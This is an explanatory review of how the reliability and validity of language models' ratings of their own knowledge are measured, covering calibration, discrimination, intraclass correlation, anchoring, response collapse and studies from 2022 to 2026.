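# Reliability and validity in language models' ratings of their own knowledge

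## What self-ratings, reliability and validity are

A self-rating is a language model's own report of how much it knows or how likely its answer is to be correct. People ask for self-ratings to help them decide how far to trust the model's output. The model can put a probability on its answer, pick a phrase such as "highly likely", or reply yes or no when someone asks whether it can solve a problem. When the model writes the rating out in its reply, researchers call it verbalized confidence, to distinguish it from figures they compute from the model's internals or from the agreement among its repeated answers.

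Models often give the same self-rating when asked repeatedly. Suppose a researcher asks a model one question ten times, and it rates its confidence in its answer at 95% every time. The model may know the answer well, and the rating may reflect that. But the model would also give the same ten ratings if it rated almost every answer at 95%, if all ten requests came in one conversation and it copied its earlier rating, or if the question merely resembled ones that most models get right. The researcher can't tell from the ten ratings alone which explanation is correct. Psychologists had this problem with questionnaires long before language models existed, and their two main terms, reliability and validity, distinguish things that the word "consistent" conflates.

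### What a model can rate

Most research on confidence concerns answers the model has already given. In a typical prompt, from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model receives a multiple-choice question, the four options and its own earlier answer. It must then choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1), without giving reasons. Such a rating has a clear criterion (an outside fact to check it against), namely whether the answer was right.

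A model can also predict its success before it tries. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) calls this a "prospective judgement" and elicits it with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model could answer without the accompanying paragraph of context. The model has less information for this judgement because it hasn't produced an answer yet.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, collects ratings before and after a model solves each problem. In the first prompt, Kale tells the model not to solve the problem, but to consider the number of steps and the possible ways to fail, then output a percentage. Kale then has the model solve the problem and, in a last prompt, give the probability that its answer is correct. Kale names the two ratings after the "feeling of knowing" and the "judgement of learning" in research on human memory.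 These names are analogies and are not evidence that a model does what a person does.

Ratings of knowledge about a whole topic are further removed from any single answer. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LADDER*, had 18 models estimate their own accuracy in each of 20 subjects from MMLU, a large set of exam-style multiple-choice questions. The criterion for such an estimate is the model's average accuracy over many questions. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) reports that some models show awareness of how much they know about the topics tested, but cautions that this need not hold for every topic.

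A model can do well at one of these tasks and poorly at another. For example, it could correctly estimate that it does better in biology than in formal logic, yet fail to indicate which of its biology answers are wrong.

### Reliability

The classical account of measurement splits every observed score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

A question's true score is the average self-rating the model would give it over endless repetitions under the same conditions. The error is the chance difference between a single rating and that average. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences between true scores. The higher it is, the more consistently repeated measurements rank the same questions.

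Despite its name, a true score may not accurately reflect what the model knows. If a model inflates each of its ratings by 15 points, the inflation is part of the true score because it recurs every time the test is repeated. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of research that applies psychological methods to language models, explains that repeated testing detects only random error, so scores with a systematic bias can be reproducible and still invalid.

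Error can enter in several ways, and researchers need a different check for each. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes the checks in detail. The simplest is to repeat the same prompt in 5 to 100 independent sessions, depending on how much the replies vary. The sessions must be separate because an earlier reply left in the conversation can influence the next one. Some software also stores replies and returns the stored copy when it receives an identical request, which would produce perfect agreement without any new measurement.

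The results of these repeats depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At zero, the model always takes the most probable continuation. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to writing "95%", 35% to "80%" and the rest to other numbers. At temperature zero it will write "95%" nearly every time, so you can't tell from the repeats how close the choice was. Lin's workflow paper points out that replies can still vary at this setting because of rounding in the hardware and unannounced updates to the model.

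Another check is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. If changing the answer labels from "(A), (B)" to "1., 2." shifts the ratings, they depend partly on the labels. Lin's review cites work on moral judgements in which such trivial changes could make models switch answers more than 70% of the time. Translation is a more demanding version of the same test. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) collects ratings before and after the answer, as Kale does, and repeats this with the prompts in Marathi to see whether the ratings stay stable.

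Internal consistency is the degree to which ratings agree across items that should measure the same thing. If twenty questions all probe a model's knowledge of organic chemistry, and the aim is one score for the topic, the ratings should be similar. Very high consistency is a warning sign, however, because, as Lin's workflow paper notes, it can come from a response set, a habit of replying in one way whatever the item. And if the aim is to find out which of the twenty answers are wrong, near-identical ratings don't help.

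The usual coefficient for repeated measurements is the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form it is

intraclass correlation = between-item variance / (between-item variance + error variance)

where the between-item variance is the spread of the true scores across questions, and the error variance is the spread of repeated ratings around each question's true score. Researchers estimate it from a table with one row per question and one column per run. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) gives the working formula, (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE), where MSR is the mean square between rows, MSE is the residual mean square and k is the number of columns. On average MSR equals the error variance plus k times the between-item variance, while MSE equals the error variance alone. Substituting these makes k cancel and leaves the simple ratio. This version ignores a shift that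 affects every question alike, such as a second run in which each rating is ten points higher. A stricter version, for absolute agreement, counts such a shift against the ratings.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) applies the coefficient to language models that grade other models' answers, and treats values below 0.60 as "poor to moderate". *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) follows a different convention, with 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 as the borders between poor, moderate, good and excellent. The borders are rules of thumb. The structure of the ratio matters more, because it contains a comparison that repeated ratings of one question leave out. Three invented models show this:

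| Model | Between-item variance | Error variance | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ratings range widely, repeats differ by about 10 points | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| B: ratings barely differ between questions, repeats differ by about 2 points | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| C: 95% on every question, every time | 0 | 0 | 0/0, undefined |

Model B is five times steadier than model A on any single question but far less reliable, because its variation between runs, though small, is still larger than the differences between its ratings of different questions. Two runs would therefore rank the questions quite differently. Model C gives every question the same rating on every run, so it has no reliability coefficient, because there is no ranking for a second run to reproduce. Adding a trace of random noise to C's ratings would make its coefficient zero. Yin and colleagues had the same problem with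 rank correlation, which is undefined when an estimator gives every subject the same value.

The ten ratings of 95% therefore cannot yield a reliability coefficient, because they all come from one question and estimating between-item variance requires many. A researcher would have to ask the model a varied set of questions, each several times.

### The ceiling that reliability sets

Random error weakens the correlation between a measure and anything else. If the errors in two measures are independent of each other and of the true scores, then

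observed correlation = correlation of true scores × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the criterion)

Since the correlation between true scores cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Lin's review gives the example of a measure with a reliability of 0.40 and a criterion free of error. The highest correlation a study could find is √0.40, or about 0.63, however close the underlying relationship. If the criterion has a reliability of 0.80, the maximum drops to √0.32, or about 0.57.

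The criterion for self-ratings is usually whether each answer was marked right or wrong. These marks contain errors too, so a gap between a self-rating and a score can come from an error in either one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists several sources of error in scores, including mistakes in answer keys and questions that appeared in the model's training data. One result from Yin and colleagues may be an example of a scoring error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated its accuracy at sorting words as 80% but scored zero on fifteen questions. The scoring program searched the reply for the expected string, so it could have marked a correctly sorted list wrong because the layout was different.

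Because of this ceiling, a strong observed correlation requires reliable ratings, but reliable ratings can still be unrelated to correctness because the formula sets no minimum. Ratings with a reliability of 0.90 can correlate with correctness at anything up to 0.95, including zero. For example, a model might give long questions low ratings and short ones high ratings, identically on every run, yet answer the short ones no more accurately. Something similar may happen with personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between runs, as well as a gap between self-report and behaviour. Those questionnaires measure traits rather than knowledge, so they illustrate the logic but don't settle the matter for confidence ratings.

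Low reliability is also easier to fix than low validity, because averaging repeated ratings reduces random error. By a standard formula, if single ratings have a reliability of 0.40, the mean of ten independent ratings has a reliability of about 0.87, which raises the ceiling on validity from 0.63 to 0.93. The gains shrink with more ratings, and for the model graders in *The Coin Flip Judge?* they were small beyond about 20. Averaging doesn't correct a fixed bias, and it has no effect if the model always gives the same answer, since the mean of ten ratings of 95% is still 95%.

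### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is meant to measure. Sometimes a score can be checked directly against a criterion. A researcher who only wants to predict which answers are correct, for example, only needs to compare the ratings with correctness. The claim that a rating reflects what a model knows needs more evidence, because a model can answer correctly without knowing the answer. If it guesses at random among four options, it will be right about a quarter of the time.

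*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses claims of this kind. It defines a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety, that the investigator postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance. Construct validity applies when no single criterion fully defines the attribute. The investigator then has to state what the construct should and should not be related to, derive predictions and test them. The outcome is a stronger or weaker argument for one interpretation of the scores, rather than proof that the test is valid.

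Cronbach and Meehl wrote that whether high stability is encouraging depends on the theory of the construct. A model's stored knowledge does not change between two runs of the same version, so a good measure of it should stay stable. The measure should also change when the knowledge changes, for instance when a researcher supplies a document that contains the answer. Cronbach and Meehl considered a retest after an experimental intervention more powerful than a plain retest. They also described a reasoning test whose scores depended strongly on a tendency to choose "probably true" over "certainly true", regardless of the item. Ratings from a model that tends to answer "95%" regardless of the question would have the same problem.

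In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) placed reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Running one prompt ten times tests reliability, because the method is the same each time. Rewording the prompt changes the method only slightly, so it still mostly tests reliability.

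Agreement between different methods is convergent evidence. A self-rating can be compared with sampling agreement, the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that match. If the answers tend to match on questions where the model states high confidence, two fairly separate procedures support the same conclusion.

Convergent evidence is not enough by itself, because a measure can also correlate strongly with measures of different things. Discriminant evidence is the absence of such correlations. If a model's confidence followed the length of its answers as closely as it followed their correctness, there would be reason to doubt that confidence measures knowledge. Campbell and Fiske stressed that correlations can invalidate a test by being too high as well as by being too low.

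Method variance is variation in scores that comes from the form of a question rather than its content. Campbell and Fiske cite an old study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, far more than anyone would expect of the traits themselves. The likely cause was the raters' general impression of each teacher. Two self-ratings may similarly agree because they share a percentage scale and a prompt. To separate the effects of method and trait, a researcher needs to measure several traits with several methods, as in Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix.

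### Calibration and discrimination

Studies of model confidence mostly check ratings against correctness, in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers at that confidence. When a well-calibrated model rates answers at 70%, about 70% of them are right. Researchers commonly summarize calibration with expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin, so a perfect score is zero. Forecasters call this property "reliability", and the "reliability curves" of Yin and colleagues show calibration, not consistency over repeats.

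Discrimination is how well the ratings separate correct from incorrect answers. It is different from discriminant evidence. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Among all possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, this is the share in which the correct answer has the higher rating, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

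If a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and rates every answer at 80%, its calibration error is zero, because all the answers fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 80%. Its AUROC is 0.5, because all 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the ratings cannot help anyone find the 20 errors. If the model instead rated its 80 correct answers at 99% and its 20 wrong ones at 98%, the AUROC would be 1, but the calibration error would be about 0.19, because the model would be far too confident overall. A fixed rating of 95% would have a calibration error of 0.15 on these questions and, like any other constant rating, an AUROC of 0.5.

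Constants also do well in practice on measures that reward only closeness. Yin and colleagues scored each model's subject estimates as one minus their average distance from its actual accuracy. For Mistral-7B, a small model that answered 41.6% of questions correctly, a constant guess of 50% for every subject scored 0.745, while the model's own estimates scored 0.677. The constant also beat the self-estimates of three other models. The remaining 14 models beat the constant, but this was easy for the strongest of them, because a model that is right 96% of the time can beat a guess of 50% by rating itself highly on every subject, without identifying its weak ones.

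The two properties can also change separately in the same model. In Kale's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted its success on mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, and a calibration error of 0.19. GPT-5.4 had twice the calibration error on the same kind of problem, but an AUROC of 0.72. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 had worked out its answers, its calibration error improved to 0.11 and its AUROC to 0.79. On logic problems, its calibration error also fell after it answered, from 0.34 to 0.27, but its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70, a drop not much larger than the spread between repetitions of the experiment.

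## The view that steady self-ratings reflect knowledge

The simplest explanation of a steady self-rating is that the model has information about what it knows and reports it. A model's knowledge stays the same from one session to the next, so a rating based on it should too. Random noise would differ between sessions, so ratings that repeat closely must come from something stable. The ratings also predict external facts, especially which of the model's answers are right.

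Only the last step connects the ratings to knowledge, because a fixed habit could also produce stable ratings that repeat. For example, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models a ten-item questionnaire on self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to cope. About 95% of the ratings were identical across runs, but the ratings did not match how well the models performed their tasks. Careful supporters of the view therefore rely on whether ratings predict outcomes. They expect steady ratings if the view is right, and they need some steadiness because reliability limits validity, but they don't treat it as sufficient. Most of the research that supports the view checks ratings against outcomes and pays little attention to whether the ratings repeat.

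### The first large tests

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The paper measures two quantities, neither of which the model writes out as a number.

The first, P(True), concerns an answer the model has already given. The researchers sample an answer, put it into a new prompt as a "proposed answer", and ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". It mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, but was reasonably well calibrated with twenty. It also improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt showed five of the model's own sampled answers before asking about one of them. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers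 overall.

The second quantity, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues had each model answer every question in a trivia set 30 times. If the model got 20 answers right, the researchers added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole network to predict these labels. P(IK) therefore shows what a model can learn to report about itself, which may be more than it reports when asked without this training.

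P(IK) worked well on new trivia questions, but other kinds of task were a harder test. The table shows the results for the largest model, with 52 billion parameters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

| Task | AUROC / Brier score, training on trivia only | AUROC / Brier score, training on the first four tasks |
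|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Completing a story (LAMBADA) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

When the model was trained on trivia alone, its discrimination was above chance on every new task, but its calibration was often poor and it was mostly underconfident. The worst case was LAMBADA, where the model gave nearly all questions a low P(IK) and its Brier score was much worse than a constant 50% would have scored.

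Kadavath and colleagues also recognized that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether the particular model can answer it. To test this, they compared two models with the same architecture but different training data on the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. P(IK) therefore reflected some information specific to each model, but the averages differed by only about six percentage points.

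Their most direct evidence that P(IK) responds to knowledge came from adding information to the prompt. For an obscure question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. When the researchers put an encyclopedia article containing the answer before the question, it rose to 78%. Across the trivia set, articles raised P(IK) on average, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. On mathematical word problems, correct hints raised P(IK), misleading hints raised it less, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

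A model's rating of its own knowledge should change when added text is evidence about its chance of answering correctly. An article that contains the answer makes a correct answer more likely, so the rating should rise, and this rise does not show that the model is suggestible. A model is suggestible if an arbitrary earlier rating pulls its next one towards it, because that number does not affect its chance of success. Other numbers can be evidence. When Yin and colleagues gave 18 models their own measured accuracy in each subject and asked them to report it, all 18 reproduced the figures exactly. That was the right response, although it shows only that the models could read the figures.

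Later work changed both the models and the method. Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models trained only to predict text. The chatbots people use have been trained further, often with human ratings as the reward. In a brief test of such models in the same paper, their probabilities looked badly miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature. Many companies also don't disclose their models' probabilities, so researchers have turned to verbalized confidence. Researchers still study P(True), and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares it with stated confidence and repeated answers in two recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.

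*When to Trust Context* (2025) offers some support for this view in the case of stated confidence. It uses repeated sampling to sort questions by how well each of five models knows them. When a model stated a confidence of at least 0.95, the question was in the "highly known" group more than 95% of the time. This result means less if most questions were in that group anyway, but confidence below 0.70 rarely went with highly known questions, so the ratings did separate the two ends of the range.

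### A possible mechanism

If ratings carry information about the answer, a model must form that information somewhere. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for it inside Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google DeepMind, where they work. They compared two hypotheses. Under the "just-in-time" hypothesis, the model works out its confidence only when someone asks for it. Under "cached retrieval", the model forms a confidence signal as it finishes the answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked.

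The test relies on the fact that these models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces such as words or punctuation marks. Each token passes through a series of layers, and the computation at any token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The main prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, the instructions for rating and a colon, in that order, and the model then gave its rating. The computation at the line break therefore cannot draw on the request for a rating. If the activations (the numbers the model computes internally) at that point already determine the rating, that is evidence against the just-in-time hypothesis.

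Kumaran and colleagues intervened on the activations in several ways:

- **Steering.** They found the direction in which activations differ between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and pushed the model along it. At the line break this raised or lowered the stated confidence, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break did nothing.
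- **Patching.** They overwrote the activations of the answer with averages from other trials, and the ratings fell to the lowest category. Putting back the original activation at the line break, in a single layer, partly restored the ratings.
- **Noising.** They replaced the activation at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which partly disrupted the ratings.
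- **Swapping.** They moved the activation at the line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, though the question and answer were the same as before. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two trials of similar confidence served as a control for general disruption, and the shifts went beyond that.

The swaps count against the possibility that the line break merely holds a copy of the answer. In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the flow of information between tokens, using a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When information could not flow from the line break to the final colon, the rating changed in about 21% of trials, against about 10% in a control condition. When it could not flow directly from the question and answer to the colon, the rating changed no more often than in the control. This fits cached retrieval,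 but blocking the flow from the line break did not have the same effect with the longer original prompt. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the signal can take other routes through the more than one hundred tokens in between.

Kumaran and colleagues then asked whether the stored signal reflects more than how readily the model produced the answer, as measured by the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures of token probability together explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38.0%. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. They found the same role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B, and most of the pattern in Magistral Small, which reasons at length before it answers. They regard cached retrieval as the main route to a rating but not the only one, and leave open whether it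 amounts to introspection in a strong sense.

These results rule out the idea that the model makes up a number when the request arrives, but they are weaker evidence that the number is right. Gemma's ratings separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. So the extra content helps to explain the model's ratings, but it did not make them better than token probabilities at finding errors. The mechanism would also produce steady ratings whether or not the evaluation stored at the line break is a good one, because the same question and answer lead to the same activations there every time.

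### Choices in place of stated numbers

Another worry about self-ratings is that models are trained on extensive human writing about confidence and doubt, so they can produce convincing reports of either without using any information about themselves. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids this problem by testing models' behavior instead of asking for reports. The approach comes from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a trial when they are unsure. If a model acts differently on the questions it would get wrong, it must have some information about which ones they are.

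Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on difficult science questions and obscure factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Each model first answered every question in a baseline test. It then played the Delegate Game, which had two phases. In the first, the prompt showed the model 50 questions and whether a fictional teammate had answered each one correctly, so that the model could judge the teammate's ability. In the second, the model received new questions one at a time and either answered each one or passed it to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. A model that can recognize gaps in its knowledge should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong in the baseline test.

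A model might also pass on questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely the decisions follow baseline correctness after removing the effects of other variables, including topic, question length and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still showed a significant relationship, though few did on all four question sets. The highest partial correlation for any model on any set was 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the remaining variation.

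Baseline correctness is a rough measure of confidence, since an unsure model can guess right. For models whose probabilities were available, Ackerman also used entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several options and low when it puts most of it on one. The partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. On both measures, newer models generally did better.

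The models made limited use of this information and often followed misleading cues. Several delegated more when a factual question asked for a number, although they were better than average at such questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of the better player alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Willingness to delegate also differed between models for reasons unrelated to knowledge. An interim report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too rarely. A model can thus have useful information about its chances of answering correctly and still set its threshold for delegating badly, much as it can discriminate well and be poorly calibrated.

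In a control experiment, Ackerman asked the models that disclose probabilities to rate, on an eight-step scale, how confident they were of getting each question right. In most comparisons, these ratings followed surface signs of difficulty more closely than the delegation choices did, and followed entropy less closely. When Claude Opus 4.1 could explain its decisions, it variously put its own first-phase score at 22%, 64% and 36%, though in that setup it had received no feedback on its answers. The game is therefore better evidence that models have some information about what they know than that their ratings reflect it.

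Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether models can anticipate their own answers. Ackerman shows the model a question from the baseline test and tells it, sometimes falsely, that its earlier answer was wrong, without revealing that answer. The model must then choose a different answer, which it can do deliberately only if it can tell what it would have said. Since any change of wording makes models switch some answers, in a control prompt Ackerman instead tells the model that its earlier answer was lost. The score is the increase in the share of changed answers from the control to the game, divided by the largest possible increase. For example, if a model changes 20% of its answers after the control prompt and 50% in the game, its score is 30/80, or about 0.38.

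Many models changed their answers more often in the game, but at best only half as much as they should have. Some of the increase could have come from guessing, picking implausible options or answering more erratically. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain. Binder and colleagues had already shown that models can learn to predict their own responses through extra training, whereas Ackerman's models had none for this task. But knowing what one would answer is a different ability from knowing whether it would be right, and the models that did best in one game did not always do best in the other.

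Ackerman acknowledges that some surface cues may have escaped the controls and that companies may have trained certain models to identify the kinds of question they are bad at. The tokens of a possible answer might also compete directly with the token for delegating, so that a model would delegate when its answer was weak without assessing itself. Ackerman addressed this concern with a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

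### Rankings of topics

The studies so far concern single questions. Deshpande, Cerezci and colleagues (2026), in *Have (A)I Seen this Before?*, asked models how well they know whole topics, because students who use a model to learn may not notice when it knows too little about a topic. For 15 topics, they compared direct scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, with rankings of the topics against each other. A third method, anchored ranking, has the model compare each document with a set of documents that already have expert scores. (This is unrelated to anchoring on an earlier rating.) Human experts separately rated how well a language model would know the material.

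Anchored rankings agreed best with the experts, with rank correlations from 0.74 to 1.0 across models and ways of presenting the documents. Overall rankings came next and direct scores last. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* similarly reports that models give more useful confidence estimates when they compare questions than when they score each one separately. One likely reason is that a model can give every topic a 4 out of 5, whereas ranking requires it to distinguish between them.

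Agreement with experts is harder to interpret, because the experts' ratings are themselves estimates of what a model knows and can't serve as a standard the way marked answers can. An expert may assume that a model knows a topic well because people write about it a lot, and the model may rank the topic highly for the same reason. Their ratings could then agree even if neither had any information about the model's actual performance. Deshpande and colleagues found that the number of search results from Bing, Google and Wikipedia matched the models' self-assessments only weakly and inconsistently, which is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. But search counts may be a poor measure of a topic's prominence and may miss cues that experts and models both use.

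A ranking by prominence could still predict accuracy fairly well, because models tend to know more about topics that appear often in their training data. But it would be an inference from general facts about language models, and it would fail for a famous topic that this model happens to handle badly. In the anchored method, the expert scores of the reference documents may also have helped bring the model's rankings into line with the experts'. With only 15 topics, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. A stronger test would measure the model's accuracy on each topic, as Yin and colleagues did for school and university subjects, and look at the topics where the experts were wrong.

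### Results from late 2026

The most capable language models at a given time, called frontier models, now take on tasks whose outcome nobody knows in advance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used such tasks to rule out one explanation for good self-ratings, that the model recognizes a question whose answer it has seen. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then attempted them all over about three weeks. The researchers removed problems that someone had already solved or that had a faulty statement, which left 87.

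The model solved nine of the 87 problems (10.3%) with computer-checked proofs, while its average forecast was 61.7%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by forecasting 50% every time. But it tended to give higher forecasts to the problems it solved (AUROC 0.714). It solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% and five of the other 70.

This is the right kind of evidence for the view, because the ratings predicted something that neither the model nor anyone else could have looked up, but it is limited. With nine successes, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the AUROC at about 0.52 to 0.91. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the problems as independent, although a single argument settled two of them and another settled three. The model also chose the problems itself and discarded any it rated below 50%,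 so the study can't show whether it recognizes a hopeless problem. The analysis uses only one forecast per problem, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts were steady.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their chance of success before attempting practical computer tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository. All three were overconfident. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of tasks, and two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

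GLM-5.2 also had the best Brier score on the easier set, 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. However, it succeeded in 72.8% of its attempts there, and a constant forecast of 72.8% would have scored about 0.20. Its advantage over the small models therefore doesn't establish that it could tell which tasks it would fail.

It is also uncertain whether self-knowledge improves as models become more capable. The newer models Ackerman tested were better at delegating, but *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds no detectable advantage for frontier models over small ones in predicting their own behavior, such as whether they will flatter a user. The frontier models' predictions matched smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. Predicting behavior is different from rating factual knowledge, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model's self-ratings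 contain more information specific to that model.

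## The view that steadiness comes from anchoring or a fixed answer

A self-rating can also be steady without reflecting the model's knowledge of the question. One cause is response collapse, in which the model gives the same or nearly the same rating to every item. Another is anchoring, in which something earlier in the conversation, usually a previous rating, shifts the next rating towards it.

A model with collapsed ratings gives its usual number in any session and on any question. Anchoring, by contrast, depends on earlier turns in the conversation, so the effect disappears when a researcher deletes them. An anchored model may also rate different questions very differently, because each conversation starts from its own first rating. That first rating can be informative even if the later ones only repeat it.

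A simple formula shows how much steadiness an anchor can create:

new rating = w × earlier rating + (1 − w) × fresh judgement

If a model's fresh judgements of one question have a standard deviation of 10 points, two ratings from separate sessions will typically differ by about 14 points. The first two ratings in one conversation will typically differ by only about 3 points if the earlier rating has a weight w of 0.8. A researcher who treated these two ratings as independent would think the model's judgement was five times steadier than it is.

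### Nearly the same rating for every question

The strongest evidence of collapse comes from small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to answer 524 trivia questions and to state their confidence after each answer as a percentage from 0 to 100. Cacioli predicted in advance that, on average, more than 60% of the ratings would be 95 or higher. The average was 91.7%, and individual models ranged from 72.4% to 96.8%. Most of the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a rating below 50.

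Cacioli ran the models at temperature zero, so the ratings should also repeat almost exactly. They contained a little information, with AUROC values from 0.527 to 0.683, but it would be hard to use. If a model is wrong on 30% of questions and rates 97% of its answers at 95 or above, at most a tenth of its errors can be among the answers rated below 95. All seven models failed the validity screen Cacioli applied.

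Cacioli's data also contain evidence against the view that these models have nothing to report. Each question's average rating across the models had a correlation of 0.50 with the question's difficulty. Cacioli concludes that the models have information about individual questions but lose it when they write down a rating. They can't lose all of it, since the averages consist of written ratings. Averaging across seven models probably helps because it collects the few low ratings that each model gives. A correlation with difficulty doesn't show that a model can tell which questions it will itself get wrong. One model, a small version of DeepSeek R1 that reasons before answering, also gave lower ratings when its reasoning was longer, with a correlation of −0.36 after Cacioli controlled for difficulty.

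To check whether numbers were the problem, Cacioli also asked models to choose one of ten phrases instead of a number. The results were worse. Five models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, and most replies from the other two were unusable. The prompt asked about "the answer above" before the model had given one, so some models may have rated their confidence without answering the question. This makes the result weak evidence about phrases in general.

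Phrases worked better in trivia experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, who asked Gemma 3 27B for a rating only after it had answered. Its ratings leaned high but included both ends of the scale, with a calibration error of 0.12, so collapse is not inevitable. Both the model's size and the prompt differed from those in Cacioli's study, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

Even a large model can give almost every question the same rating. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked Gemma 4 31B for ratings from 0 to 100 on difficult questions with ten options each. More than 98% of its ratings were 100, although all four models in the experiment answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. When Kumaran asked for one of ten phrases instead, Gemma's ratings varied enough to help predict its later decisions. The uniform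 ratings in this case depended on the rating format, so they don't show that the model was unable to tell questions apart.

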